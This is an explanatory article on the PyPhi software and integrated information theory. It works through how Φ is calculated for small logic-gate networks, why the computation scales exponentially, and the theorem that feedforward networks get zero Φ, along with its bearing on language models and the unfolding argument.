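# PyPhi and what integrated information theory says about machine consciousness

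## What does PyPhi calculate, and how?

PyPhi is an open-source Python package that does the calculations for integrated information theory (IIT). The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed IIT in 2004 as a theory of consciousness, meaning experience of any kind. Its central claim is that a physical system is conscious to the degree that its causal power over itself does not reduce to the causal power of its parts. The user gives PyPhi a small network of on/off elements, such as logic gates or very simplified neurons. PyPhi returns a number, Φ ("big phi"), that measures this irreducibility, along with a description of the causal relations behind it.

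PyPhi comes from Tononi's own group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and its lead developer was William Mayner. Mayner recounts in his doctoral dissertation, *Integrated Information Theory* (2023), that PyPhi began as the engine behind a web page for computing and displaying IIT's structures. It was first released in 2014 and became the main tool of researchers working on the theory. *PyPhi* (Mayner, Marshall and colleagues, 2018), the paper that documents the software, presents it as the reference implementation of IIT, meaning the version against which others can check their own calculations. People still use it that way. *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (October 2026), a set of computer-checked proofs about IIT, credits PyPhi both for checking its numerical work and for suggesting two of its theorems.

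Calculating IIT's key quantity requires software because the theory defines it through searches nested inside other searches. In a network of three elements, there are seven possible groups of elements. The calculation pairs each group with seven groups of possible causes and seven of possible effects, making 98 pairs, and tries many ways of splitting each pair. It repeats all of this for each of six ways of cutting the whole network in two. With PyPhi, the whole calculation takes a few lines of code. The documentation page *IIT 3.0 Paper (2014)* uses such code to go through the theory's 2014 paper figure by figure.

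### The five postulates

IIT starts from experience and works towards physics. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, set out version 3.0 of the theory, the one that the 2018 software paper implements. They begin with properties that they take every experience to have, and they call these axioms. Integration is one of them: seeing a red triangle is more than seeing a triangle without colour plus a red patch without shape. From the axioms they infer postulates, which are properties that a physical system must have in order to be conscious. Mayner and colleagues list five:

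- Intrinsic existence: the system must act on itself, and not only on things outside it.
- Composition: the system must have parts with causal power inside the whole.
- Information: its causal power must be specific, favouring some states over others.
- Integration: the whole must have causal power beyond what its parts have separately.
- Exclusion: where sets of elements overlap, only the most irreducible set counts.

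Oizumi and colleagues regard the axioms as self-evident and the postulates as unproven assumptions. Mayner acknowledges that several philosophers and neuroscientists reject the axioms, or the step from axioms to postulates. PyPhi takes the postulates as given and turns each into an operation on a table of numbers, so it has no bearing on that dispute.

### The table of transitions

Mayner and colleagues work through an example from the 2014 paper, a system of three logic gates. A is an OR gate, which turns on if B or C (or both) was on one time step earlier. B is an AND gate, which turns on only if A and C were both on. C is an XOR gate, which turns on if exactly one of A and B was on. At the moment of the analysis, A is on and B and C are off (state 100, in the order A, B, C).

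PyPhi's input is the transition probability matrix (TPM), a table that gives, for every state of the network, the probability of each next state. These gates involve no chance, so the table can simply list what follows what:

| State now (A, B, C) | Next state (A, B, C) |
|---|---|
| 000 | 000 |
| 100 | 001 |
| 010 | 101 |
| 110 | 100 |
| 001 | 100 |
| 101 | 111 |
| 011 | 101 |
| 111 | 110 |

Building the table requires setting the network to each of its eight states and recording the state that follows. Watching the network run would not be enough. Once in state 100, it alternates between 100 and 001 forever. B stays off throughout, so an observer could not tell whether B is an AND gate or a gate that never turns on. IIT concerns what the elements would do under every condition, including conditions that never arise, so the table has to come from intervention. For the same reason, the calculation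 treats all eight earlier states as equally likely, however often the network visits them.

The method also assumes that elements influence one another only from one time step to the next, and that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. Both assumptions hold exactly for three gates with known wiring, but Mayner and colleagues warn that a table estimated from recordings, such as those of a brain's electrical activity, may violate them.

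### What one gate implies about the past and the future

IIT calls any group of elements in its current state a mechanism. A purview is a group of elements whose previous or next state the mechanism constrains. IIT expresses this constraint as a probability distribution, called a cause repertoire for the previous state and an effect repertoire for the next state.

With all three gates as the purview, the cause repertoire of A alone gives the probability of each state the gates could have been in just before, given that A is on now. Six of the eight rows in the table lead to A being on, so each of those six earlier states gets a probability of 1/6. The other two, 000 and 100, get zero because B and C are both off in them, and A is an OR gate, which is on only if at least one of its inputs was on. This doesn't show whether A itself was on before, because A has no connection to itself.

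The effect repertoire gives the probabilities of possible states one time step later. To calculate it, PyPhi holds the mechanism in its current state and randomizes everything else. With A on and C random, the AND gate B comes on half the time. If A were random too, B would come on only a quarter of the time, so A being on makes B more likely to come on next.

### Working out one φ

IIT's integration postulate counts only the constraint that a group of elements places on the past or the future beyond what its members do separately. φ ("small phi") measures that constraint. To calculate it, PyPhi divides a mechanism and its purview into parts and replaces the signals between the parts with independent random noise, an operation called a cut. It then recomputes the repertoire and measures its distance from the original. PyPhi tries every permitted division and keeps the one that changes the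 repertoire least. φ is the size of that change, so a φ of zero means that some division leaves the repertoire unchanged and the group adds nothing to what its parts do separately.

One case is small enough to do by hand. The mechanism and the purview are both all three gates, and the calculation predicts the next state. The table shows that 100 leads to 001 with certainty. Cutting only B, the AND gate, off from its inputs replaces them with two random signals, so B comes on one time in four. The next state is then 001 with probability 3/4 and 011 with probability 1/4.

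The distance between the two repertoires is the earth mover's distance. If probability is pictured as earth piled on the possible states, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one repertoire into the other. The work of moving earth from one state to another is the amount moved times the number of elements in which the two states differ. Here a quarter of the earth moves from 001 to 011, which differ only in B, so the distance is 1/4 × 1 = 1/4.

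Cutting off one of the other gates makes a larger difference. With two random inputs, the OR gate A would be on three times in four, when it should be off, which is a difference of 3/4. The XOR gate C would be off half the time, when it should be on, which is a difference of 1/2. No other division gives a smaller difference than 1/4, so φ = 1/4 for this mechanism and this purview.

The effect of the number of differing elements is clearer in another of the paper's examples, the constraint that B and C together place on the previous state of A and B. Before the cut, the repertoire gives a probability of 2/3 that both were off and 1/3 that both were on. The cut that changes the repertoire least makes both probabilities 1/2. This moves 1/6 of the probability between states that differ in two elements, so φ is 2 × 1/6, or 1/3.

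### From φ to concepts

The 1/4 above is the φ of one pairing. PyPhi repeats the calculation for every purview and keeps the one with the highest φ. For the three gates together, looking forward, φ is higher when the purview leaves out B. If the purview is only A and C, the least damaging cut makes a difference of 1/2 instead of 1/4, because cutting off B is no longer an option.

This is the exclusion postulate applied to single mechanisms. Oizumi and colleagues defend it as a version of Occam's razor, arguing that one should not multiply causes beyond necessity. Without it, a neuron with a few strong synapses and many weak ones could have many overlapping "causes" of its firing, such as the strong synapses, the strong ones plus some weak ones, or all of them plus stray molecules nearby. This is a reason to choose one cause, but choosing the one with the highest φ requires a further premise,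 which they also supply, that the more difference something makes, the more it exists. A reader may well accept the first premise without accepting the second.

A mechanism has a concept if its best cause and its best effect both have φ above zero, and the concept's φ is the smaller of the two values. For A, the best cause has φ = 1/6 and the best effect has φ = 1/4, so the concept has φ = 1/6. The smaller value is used because an element that receives signals from the system but sends none back has causes in the system but no effects there. An outside observer could learn something about the system from such an element, but the element could never make a difference to the system itself.

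Six of the seven possible mechanisms in the example have a concept; the exception is A and C together. B is an AND gate, so with C off, B will be off next whatever A does. C's influence on A and A's influence on C run along separate connections. Every effect of the pair therefore splits into an effect of A and an effect of C, and φ is zero. The six concepts make up the network's cause-effect structure.

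### From concepts to Φ

To calculate Φ, PyPhi cuts the whole network instead of a single mechanism. It divides the elements into two parts and replaces the signals from one part to the other with noise, in one direction only. It then recalculates every concept and measures how much the cause-effect structure has changed. Φ is the change from the cut that alters the structure least.

The cuts run one way because IIT requires each part both to affect the rest and to feel its effects. Oizumi and colleagues compare a part that fails this test to an employee who transcribes the recording of a board meeting. The board affects the transcriber, but a transcriber with no way of giving feedback is no integral part of the board. (The same requirement gives a network without loops a Φ of zero.)

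In the three-gate network the least damaging cut silences the signals from A and B to C. This is what happens to the concepts:

| Mechanism | φ before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/6 | intact |
| B | 1/6 | intact |
| C | 1/4 | lost |
| A and B | 1/4 | lost |
| B and C | 1/3 | lost |
| A, B and C | 1/2 | lost |
| A and C | 0 (no concept) | no concept |

Two concepts survive the cut because of how the system is wired. The concept of A depends on signals from B and C into A, and from A into B. The concept of B depends on signals from A and C into B, and from B into A. None of these signals goes into C, so the cut doesn't affect them. C by itself loses its only inputs, and therefore its causes.

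The distance at this level is an extended form of the earth mover's distance, in which φ is moved between concepts. Each concept has a location, fixed by its cause and effect repertoires. An empty location, the "null concept", stands for the case where no mechanism constrains anything. When a cut destroys a concept, its φ must be moved to the null concept, which adds the amount of φ times the distance moved to the total.

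The cause repertoire of A's concept is 1/3 away from the unconstrained one, and its effect repertoire is 1/4 away, for a total distance of 7/12. Multiplying this by the concept's φ of 1/6 gives about 0.097. B's concept contributes the same. PyPhi calculates a total of 2.11 for all six concepts. Subtracting the 0.19 contributed by the two surviving concepts, A's and B's, leaves 1.92, which is the Φ of the network in state 100 and matches the value in the 2014 paper.

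The figure has no natural unit. It is a product of probabilities and counts of differing elements, and is meaningful only in comparison with other values calculated using the same settings. PyPhi offers several distance measures and several schemes for dividing mechanisms, and the choice can change Φ. Its default settings now follow IIT 4.0, the 2023 version, which measures differences differently, so reproducing 1.92 requires loading the IIT 3.0 settings first.

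### Which elements count

To determine whether A, B and C are the right set of elements to analyse, PyPhi calculates Φ for every set within the network, holding the elements outside the set fixed in their current state. A set whose Φ exceeds that of every overlapping set is a complex, and according to IIT only complexes are conscious. Single elements do not qualify in version 3.0 because they cannot be divided. In the example, the full set of three is the complex, so none of the pairs inside it is one.

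The search matters more in bigger networks. In 2014, Oizumi and colleagues placed the same three gates inside a larger network and found three complexes: a main one of A, B and C, and two smaller pairs, D with E and F with G. PyPhi now finds only two complexes among elements A to G: A, B and C at 1.92, and F with G at about 0.069. The gates are the same, but D and E no longer form a complex because the method changed. The 2014 calculation fixed both the past and current states of the elements outside a set, while the later software fixes only their current states. IIT ties the existence of an experience to the existence of a complex, so under the theory this change removed one conscious being from the example. This is a toy case, but it suggests that some of IIT's conclusions depend on technical choices that introspection is poorly placed to settle.

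### Reading the output

For the three gates, PyPhi outputs a Φ of 1.92 and a cause-effect structure of six concepts, each with its own φ, cause and effect. Oizumi and colleagues hold that the structure of a complex is identical to an experience, that its shape determines what the experience is like, and that Φ determines how much consciousness there is. On that reading, three logic gates in state 100 have a very faint experience. Oizumi and colleagues accept this, writing that "simple systems can be minimally conscious".

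Someone who rejects the identity can still accept every number above. Φ = 1.92 follows by arithmetic from the gates, the distance measure and the rules for cutting. Researchers also use Φ as a general measure of complexity, for instance in studies of simulated organisms, without making any claim about experience. Interpreting the number as a statement about consciousness requires evidence that IIT is true, which running PyPhi on more networks cannot provide. Experimenters also cannot calculate Φ exactly for a brain and compare it with what the person reports, because the calculation is far too large. As Mayner writes, the evidence has to rest instead on measurable quantities that plausibly rise and fall with Φ.

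## Why can PyPhi analyse only about a dozen elements?

PyPhi's running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. A network of n elements has 2ⁿ − 1 groups, so each new element roughly doubles the number of groups. The calculation also searches over groups at several levels, one inside another.

PyPhi tries every way of dividing each pairing of a mechanism with a purview into two parts. Each element of the mechanism and the purview can go into either part, which gives 31 divisions when both contain three gates. PyPhi repeats the whole calculation after every one-way cut, because a cut can create concepts that the intact network lacks. It also repeats the calculation for every smaller set of elements that might be a complex.

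The table counts the steps for the full network only, without the smaller sets and before any shortcuts:

| Elements | One-way cuts | Mechanism–purview pairs | Divisions of those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 98 | 578 |
| 5 | 30 | 1,922 | 56,642 |
| 7 | 126 | 32,258 | 4.7 million |
| 10 | 1,022 | 2.1 million | 3.5 billion |
| 12 | 4,094 | 34 million | 282 billion |

PyPhi has to make the repertoire comparisons counted in the last column once for the intact network and once more for each cut. With ten elements, that comes to about 3.6 trillion comparisons.

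The comparisons also get slower. With the general method for the earth mover's distance, each element added to a purview multiplies the time by about eight. Mayner and colleagues prove that a much faster method works for effect repertoires. Given the network's present state, the next states of its elements are independent of one another, so the distance between two effect repertoires is the sum of the distances for the individual elements. This covers half of the comparisons, but cause repertoires still need the general method.

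### The bound and the measured times

Mayner and colleagues give n × 53ⁿ as a bound on how the full calculation grows with the number of elements, n. They print the formula without a multiplication sign, but it cannot mean n⁵ × 3ⁿ, because the number of mechanism–purview pairs alone grows like 4ⁿ. Each new element multiplies the bound by a little over 53, so at that rate a computer a thousand times faster could handle fewer than two extra elements. Mayner and colleagues put the practical limit at about 10 to 12 elements.

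The bound applies to PyPhi's algorithm, and someone may find a faster one. But a network of n elements can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 concepts, and any algorithm that lists them all needs time at least proportional to their number. *Computing Integrated Information (Φ) in Discrete Dynamical Systems with Multi-Valued Elements* (Gomez, Mayner et al., 2020) analysed thousands of random networks and found that the average number of concepts was close to this maximum in nearly every class.

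Mayner and colleagues timed PyPhi on rings of majority gates, which tend to take the state of most of their inputs. On 32 processor cores, finding the main complex took about 1 second for three gates, 16 seconds for five and 2.75 hours for seven. From five gates to seven, the time rose about 620-fold, while the bound rises about 3,900-fold. The bound covers networks in which every element affects every other. In a ring, each gate is connected only to its two neighbours, and PyPhi uses the missing connections to skip many purviews. It also reuses stored intermediate results.

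Even so, if the time kept rising at the measured rate, a ring of nine gates would take about ten weeks on the same machine. PyPhi can therefore realistically analyse ten to twelve elements only if the network suits its shortcuts or the user skips some of the searches.

The worm *C. elegans* has one of the smallest nervous systems that biologists study, with 302 neurons. If each neuron counts as one on/off element, the bound comes to about 10⁵²³ steps. The transition probability matrix alone would have 2³⁰² rows, or about 10⁹¹, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (roughly 10⁸⁰). A faster algorithm would solve this problem only if it could also work from a more compact description of the network.

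### Two built-in approximations

PyPhi offers two approximations, both off by default. The "cut one" approximation tries only the cuts that separate a single element from the rest, in one direction or the other. A system of n elements has 2n of these, so ten elements need 20 cuts instead of 1,022. Φ is the smallest change that any cut makes, and the approximation may skip the cut that makes it, so the result is an upper bound on the true Φ. The approximation reduced the time for the ring of seven gates from 2.75 hours to about 38 minutes.

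The "no new concepts" approximation tries every cut but rechecks only the concepts that existed before the cut. Mayner and colleagues report that new concepts are rare in many types of system, so the answer is often accurate, but the true Φ may be higher or lower.

Nilsen, Juel and Marshall (2019), in *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information*, tested both approximations on 2,032 random networks of three to six elements, small enough to calculate Φ exactly in every state. Each element turned on if its excitatory inputs outnumbered its inhibitory ones. Both approximations had correlations above 0.996 with the exact Φ. But they made it feasible to analyse only slightly larger networks, because both still require a search for concepts that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

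### Substitutes for Φ

Nilsen and colleagues also tested measures that are much cheaper than Φ and share some of its intuitions. Three of the better performers were:

- the number of states that the network can reach from some other state or from itself
- Φ*, a simplified measure of integration based on IIT 2.0, the previous version of the theory
- Lempel–Ziv complexity, which measures how poorly a record of the network's activity compresses

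Unlike Φ, these measures don't give a value for a particular state, so Nilsen and colleagues compared them with each network's peak Φ, the highest value in any of its states. The rank correlations were 0.827 for reachable states, 0.816 for Φ* and 0.722 for Lempel–Ziv complexity.

Much of this agreement came from the many networks whose peak Φ was exactly 0, because they were not integrated at all, or exactly 1, which usually meant a simple loop. Without those networks, the correlations fell to 0.703, 0.698 and 0.616. Low scores were a fairly good sign of low Φ, but networks with high scores varied widely in Φ. Nilsen and colleagues conclude that the measures may help compare groups of networks but are unreliable for single ones.

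An experiment that uses a substitute for Φ tests IIT only to the extent that the substitute follows Φ. Nilsen and colleagues treat agreement between the two in small networks as a minimum requirement. Nobody knows whether that agreement continues in networks the size of a brain, and nobody can check by calculating Φ there. Changes to the theory cause a similar problem, since Φ from IIT 2.0, calculated state by state, had a rank correlation of only 0.622 with Φ from IIT 3.0.

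### What IIT 4.0 changed

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) splits the calculation into two stages. IIT 3.0 used Φ both to find the complex and to measure how conscious it is. IIT 4.0 finds the complex with a simpler quantity, system φ, and only then works out the cause-effect structure. Φ is the sum of the φ values in that structure.

To calculate system φ, PyPhi first finds the next state that the system specifies most strongly. If the intact system gives this state a probability of p and the partitioned system gives it q, the loss is p × log₂(p/q), or zero if the partition makes the state more likely. For example, if a state is certain before the partition and has a probability of 1/4 after it, the loss is 1 × log₂ 4 = 2. PyPhi does a similar calculation for the previous state and takes the smaller of the two results.

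This removes two of the most demanding computations in IIT 3.0. PyPhi no longer recalculates all the concepts after every cut, and it compares the probabilities of single states instead of finding the earth mover's distance between whole repertoires.

Other parts of the calculation take more computation than before. A partition can now divide the system into any number of parts and cut each part's inputs, outputs or both. A system of ten elements has about 40 million such partitions, compared with 1,022 cuts in IIT 3.0, although each partition is much quicker to evaluate.

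IIT 4.0 also adds relations, which hold among concepts whose causes or effects overlap on the same elements in the same states. Any group of concepts may have a relation, so the number of relations can grow exponentially with the number of concepts, which itself grows exponentially with the number of elements. Five elements can have 31 concepts, and 31 concepts can form over two billion groups. In the example on PyPhi's *Getting started* page, a three-element system has 6 concepts and 60 relations, and the relations contribute 17.9 of its Φ of 21.0. Leaving relations out to save time would therefore discard most of Φ, which IIT 4.0 identifies with the amount of consciousness.

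The version of IIT a user gets depends on how they install PyPhi. In mid-November 2026, the standard installation command still installed PyPhi 1.2.0, and the 1.x releases implement IIT 3.0. PyPhi 2.0 uses IIT 4.0 by default, but it is still in development and users have to install it from GitHub. Version 2.0 can also calculate upper limits on Φ without going through all the combinations. These limits can rule out a high Φ but not establish one.

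### Reducing a brain recording to four elements

Researchers must simplify a brain before they can apply the exact calculation to it. Onoda (2026), in *Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep*, tested IIT's prediction that Φ falls when consciousness fades. People woken from non-REM sleep report dreams less often than people woken from REM sleep, so Φ should be lower in non-REM sleep than in REM sleep or wakefulness.

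Onoda used existing recordings from the visual cortex of 19 mice, with an average of 78 neurons per session, and from the frontal cortex of 11 rats. In the mice, Onoda pooled the neurons into four elements, one for each of four layers of the cortex. An element counted as on if any of its neurons fired within a short time window, such as 50 milliseconds. Four elements have 16 possible states. Onoda counted how often each state followed each other state and made a separate 16 × 16 table for wakefulness, non-REM sleep and REM sleep. PyPhi then calculated Φ for every state under IIT 4.0.

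In the mice, Φ was lower in non-REM sleep than in wakefulness, and it dropped further during the brief silences typical of non-REM sleep. Shuffling the order of the states brought Φ close to zero, so the result depended on how one state led to another.

But neurons in the mice also fired less in non-REM sleep. With an "any neuron fired" rule, this alone changes how often each element is on, which changes the table. When Onoda randomly deleted spikes to equalize the firing rates, the difference in Φ between non-REM sleep and wakefulness in the mice was no longer significant. But Φ was significantly lower in REM sleep than in wakefulness, which fits poorly with the idea that Φ stays high during dreams. The rat data supported the theory better, since Φ remained lower in non-REM than in REM sleep after the same correction, though only with long time windows. With windows under 100 milliseconds,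 Φ in the rats was higher in non-REM sleep than in wakefulness.

Under IIT, the right window and grouping of neurons are those that maximize irreducibility. Applying this rule fully would require repeating all the other searches for every possible grouping and timescale. Onoda tried a range of windows, but used only layers and random groups as elements.

### What the data must satisfy

Pooled recordings put strain on each of the conditions that PyPhi's input table has to meet.

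A pooled element records only whether any neuron in a layer fired. If the next state also depends on which neurons fired, or how many, earlier states may help predict it, which would violate the Markov condition that the next state depends only on the present one.

Conditional independence requires that, once the present state is known, the next state of one element gives no further information about the next state of another. Neurons can affect each other within a few milliseconds, so one layer can influence another within a single 50-millisecond window. Input from neurons outside the recording can also switch two layers on together. PyPhi rejects a 16 × 16 table that violates conditional independence, but it also accepts a more compact table that lists only each element's separate probability of being on next. The compact table always satisfies the condition because it cannot represent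 correlations between elements, so converting a recording into it can hide a violation. Onoda's main text reports no test of either condition.

Onoda also counted naturally occurring transitions instead of setting each state by intervention, so two layers driven by a common source could appear to influence each other.

The table must also have a row for every state, and rows can be missing even without noisy recordings. Gomez and colleagues examined a model of how the tumour-suppressing protein p53 interacts with its main regulator. The model has 12 states, because one of its three elements has three levels and the others have two. A standard conversion to on/off elements produces four elements with 16 states, four of which correspond to nothing in the original. The model has no rule for what follows those four states, so there are 65,536 ways to fill in their rows. Different choices can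 add different causal connections to the network, so Φ may depend on rows that describe nothing in the biology. Gomez and colleagues extended PyPhi to elements with more than two states, which lets it analyse the original model directly.

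## Why does IIT give feedforward networks a Φ of zero?

In a feedforward network, the arrows between elements form no loops, so no element can influence itself, even indirectly. IIT gives every such network a Φ of zero, whatever its size and whatever it computes. This follows from a theorem in an appendix to the PyPhi paper, where Mayner and colleagues prove that a network has a Φ of zero if it is not strongly connected. In a strongly connected network, every element can reach every other by following the arrows. A feedforward network of two or more elements never meets this condition, because two elements that can reach each other form a loop.

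### A cut with nothing to remove

Φ is the smallest change that any one-way cut makes to the cause-effect structure, so finding one cut that leaves the structure unchanged proves that Φ is zero.

1. If a network is not strongly connected, at least one element cannot reach all the others. Take that element as the starting point.
2. Put the starting element and everything it can reach into group X, and the remaining elements into group Y. Neither group is empty.
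3. No arrow runs from X to Y. If one did, the starting element could reach the arrow's target, which would then belong to X.
4. Now cut the signals from X to Y. There are none, so the transition probability matrix stays the same, and so does every concept.
5. This cut makes a change of zero. No cut can make a negative change, so Φ = 0.

The printed proof sorts the elements a little differently and contains a small error. It starts from a chosen element and assigns to Y the others that receive no direct arrow from it. In a chain from A to B to C, starting from A, this puts C in Y and leaves A and B in X, but the arrow from B to C then crosses from X to Y. The theorem still holds, because the proof works if the elements are sorted by whether the chosen one can reach them, directly or indirectly.

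In the chain, suppose that B copies A's previous state and C copies B's. C sends no signals to A or B, so X contains only C, and Y contains A and B. The cut only blocks signals from C to A and B, so it changes nothing and Φ = 0.

The chain has some causal structure. B has a concept with φ = 1/2, because A is its cause and C is its effect. Cutting the connections from A would destroy that concept and change the structure by 1/2. But IIT defines Φ by the cut that changes the structure least, and cutting the connections from C changes nothing, so Φ is zero.

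So the result depends on the rule that a cut blocks signals in only one direction. If a cut blocked them in both directions, every cut of the chain would remove at least one arrow and destroy B's concept, and Φ would be 1/2. Someone could agree that experience is unified and still doubt the assumption behind this rule, that unity requires two-way influence.

### Closing the loop

Adding an arrow from C back to A, so that A copies C, lets every element reach every other. Each of the six possible cuts now removes one arrow, so the theorem no longer applies and Φ has to be calculated. Each element has a concept with φ = 1/2. Removing the arrow from A to B takes away A's only effect and B's only cause, so two concepts disappear. Each contributes 1/2 to the change, for a total of 1. The other cuts produce the same total, so Φ = 1. *Falsification of the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*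 (Hanson, 2021) lists the same value for two gates that copy each other.

Strong connection is necessary for a positive Φ but does not guarantee one. For example, two XOR gates that each read the last states of both gates are strongly connected, because each can reach the other. Suppose both are off. The state of one gate alone has no effect on what comes next, because a random state of the other makes both outcomes equally likely. The two together do determine the next state, but they have no irreducible cause, because both gates always compute the same thing and the second adds nothing to what the first implies about the past. The pair therefore has no concepts, and its Φ is zero in IIT 3.0. IIT 4.0 measures irreducibility differently and gives the same pair a positive system φ.

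A loop may also integrate a network without giving it much Φ. Albantakis and colleagues analyse a ring of six slightly noisy elements, each copying the one before it. The ring is a complex, with a system φ of 1.74, but its Φ under IIT 4.0 is only 7.65. A network of six elements with denser and more varied connections has a Φ of 11,452.

The theorem also holds in IIT 4.0. This version allows a partition that blocks only the signals from X to Y. If there are no such signals, the probabilities are the same before and after the partition, so the logarithm of their ratio is zero, and so is system φ. However, a single element can now count as a complex if it influences itself.

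PyPhi uses the theorem as a shortcut. If the user supplies a list of connections along with the transition probability matrix, PyPhi assigns a Φ of zero to any set of elements that is not strongly connected, without trying any cuts. Checking the connections is quick even for millions of elements, so this is one of the few results of IIT that people can apply to networks far too large for the full calculation. However, leaving a real connection off the list can produce a false zero. Without a list, PyPhi assumes that any element may affect any other and has to search for the harmless cut.

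### From wiring diagrams to language models

A network with a Φ of zero can still contain a complex. Suppose that the ring of A, B and C also sends signals to a fourth element, D, which sends nothing back. The four elements together have a Φ of zero because D can't affect the others, but the ring still has its Φ of 1 and is a complex. Similarly, if a camera is connected to a recurrent network (one with loops), the camera is excluded, but the recurrent part may still be a complex. A purely feedforward network contains no complex, because every smaller set of its elements is also free of loops.

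The transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes its results to the next. Within a single pass, no layer sends anything back to an earlier one, so the usual diagram of the network is feedforward. That diagram alone doesn't show that IIT gives a language model a Φ of zero, because the arrows in the theorem stand for physical causes, not for results passed between layers.

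There are two problems with this. The first is that the model adds each token (a word or part of a word) it produces to its input and runs again, so over a whole answer, later layers influence earlier ones through the text. The second, more basic problem is that the layers are steps in a program, and the things that cause one another are transistors. A chip uses the same circuits for one layer after another, stores the results in memory and reads them back. Its memory cells and control circuits also contain loops.

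In *What we are is more than what we do*, Albantakis and Tononi (2021) acknowledge that today's digital computers "are not strictly feedforward". They still expect a computer to break down into many parts without any meaningful causal structure, but that claim is about how chips are built and needs a separate argument. The theorem would apply directly to a transformer built as a dedicated circuit, with separate hardware for every layer and no path from the output back to the input. It doesn't show whether Φ is zero when a language model runs on ordinary hardware. By the same reasoning, a program with loops in its diagram could run on hardware that has no loops.

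### Unfolding a network

The theorem is also the basis of an objection to IIT called the "unfolding argument", which Adrien Doerig and colleagues published in 2019. The argument starts from the fact that a feedforward network can reproduce the behaviour of any recurrent network over a finite time.

One way to do this is to make a copy of the recurrent network for every time step. An arrow from A to B in the original becomes an arrow from A in one copy to B in the next. Each copy receives the input for its own time step. The outputs match those of the original step by step, but every arrow points to a later copy, so there are no loops. Unfolding the three-element ring for a hundred steps takes about 300 elements. Matching an hour of a brain's behaviour in millisecond steps would take 3.6 million copies of the brain. Nobody could build that, but the argument only requires that it be possible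 in principle.

If the original network has a positive Φ, IIT implies that it contains a conscious system and that its unfolded version does not. Yet the two networks give the same answers to every question, including questions about what they are experiencing. Researchers who infer consciousness from behaviour must therefore draw the same conclusion about both, which means IIT is wrong about at least one of them. If IIT's supporters reject that inference, they need non-behavioural evidence that the networks differ in consciousness.

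Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel generalized this in 2020 as the "substitution argument". It applies to any theory whose prediction can change when one physical system is swapped for another, even though the evidence about consciousness stays the same. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, notes that the dispute also involves recurrent processing theory, which ties consciousness to feedback in the brain, if that theory requires physical feedback and not just a certain kind of algorithm.

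### Two circuits for one tollbooth

An unfolded network is normally much larger than the original, so a defender of IIT could point to the difference in size or efficiency. Hanson and Walker (2020) removed that difference in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* by designing two circuits of the same size for an electronic tollbooth that raises its barrier after eight quarters.

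Both circuits have three flip-flops, which are components that store one bit each. Three bits have eight possible states, just enough to keep count. The circuits differ in which pattern of bits stands for which count:

| Coins counted | Circuit with feedback | Circuit without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (or 8) | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 110 | 100 |
| 2 | 010 | 010 |
| 3 | 101 | 110 |
| 4 | 111 | 001 |
| 5 | 011 | 101 |
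| 6 | 001 | 011 |
| 7 | 100 | 111 |

Hanson and Walker chose the patterns for the first circuit at random, apart from 000, which raises the barrier in both circuits. Each flip-flop needs information from the other two to follow this sequence, so the circuit is strongly connected. The second circuit counts in ordinary binary, with the ones digit on the left. The first flip-flop switches with every coin, the second switches if the first was on, and the third switches if the first two were both on. Signals run from the first to the second and third, and from the second to the third, but never back.

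Hanson and Walker used PyPhi and found a Φ above zero in all eight states of the circuit with feedback. The feedforward circuit had a Φ of zero in all eight, as the theorem requires.

The exact positive values are less certain than the zeros. Hanson later showed that IIT 3.0 often leaves Φ undetermined because several purviews tie for the highest φ. The definition does not specify which of them is the mechanism's cause or effect, and different choices lead to different values of Φ. For the tollbooth circuit, Hanson found 344 possible values, none of them zero. The other circuit's Φ values remain zero despite ties as long as the same rule breaks them before and after a cut, because the two calculations are then identical.

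Hanson and Walker conclude that IIT is either already false or impossible to falsify. If a machine's behavior is the evidence for consciousness, the two tollbooths must be equally conscious, which contradicts IIT. The alternative is to use the internal bit patterns as evidence, but IIT is the only reason to think those patterns matter to experience, so the evidence could never contradict the theory's prediction.

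Albantakis and colleagues accept the facts of the example but draw the opposite conclusion. They analyse three versions of the same coin counter under IIT 4.0. Two are complexes that both have a system φ of 2, but one has a Φ of 21.01 and the other 3.64. The third has a system φ of zero and splits into three tiny complexes. They take this to illustrate that consciousness depends on what a system is rather than what it does.

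The tollbooth example is limited in two ways. The circuit "without feedback" has no feedback between its flip-flops, but each flip-flop's next state depends on its own last state. The theorem still applies because the circuit is not strongly connected, but the circuit is not strictly feedforward. A real flip-flop is also made of smaller gates that feed back into one another, so a Φ of zero for the three-bit model does not rule out a complex at that finer level.

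The circuits also differ in more than their labels. In *Causal Composition*, Albantakis and Tononi (2019) studied three-element systems that, like the tollbooths, cycle through all eight of their states. Using a simplified version of Φ, they found that some were integrated and others were not. An experimenter could tell such systems apart by intervening. In the binary counter, changing the third bit never affects what the first two do next, whereas in the other circuit it can. It is therefore possible to test whether the two tollbooths differ in Φ, but difficult to find out whether they differ in consciousness.

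### The appeal to first-person experience

Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues replied to the unfolding argument in 2019, and Niccolò Negro did so in 2020. Negro contrasts theories that start from experience with an approach that admits only evidence available from the outside. Albantakis, one of IIT's main developers, similarly objects that the argument does not allow first-person experience to validate people's reports.

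Healthy adults know from their own case that an experience goes with reporting a dot on a blank screen, which gives researchers a reason to trust that report when another healthy adult makes it. Nobody has this kind of knowledge about an unfolded network, so the same report from one is much weaker evidence of experience. On this view, researchers should test IIT on people and extend it to other systems if it succeeds, instead of treating an imagined machine's behaviour as a refutation.

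IIT predicts that brain cells that are silent but able to fire contribute to experience, while disabled cells do not, even though neither group is active. It also predicts that changing the strength of connections in the relevant part of the brain should change experience even if activity stays the same. IIT must also correctly identify which parts of the brain contribute to experience. Albantakis cites the cerebellum, which has more neurons than the cortex but does not seem to contribute to experience, and explains this by its modular and mainly feedforward anatomy. Results that contradicted these predictions would count against IIT, so it is too strong to say that nothing could falsify it.

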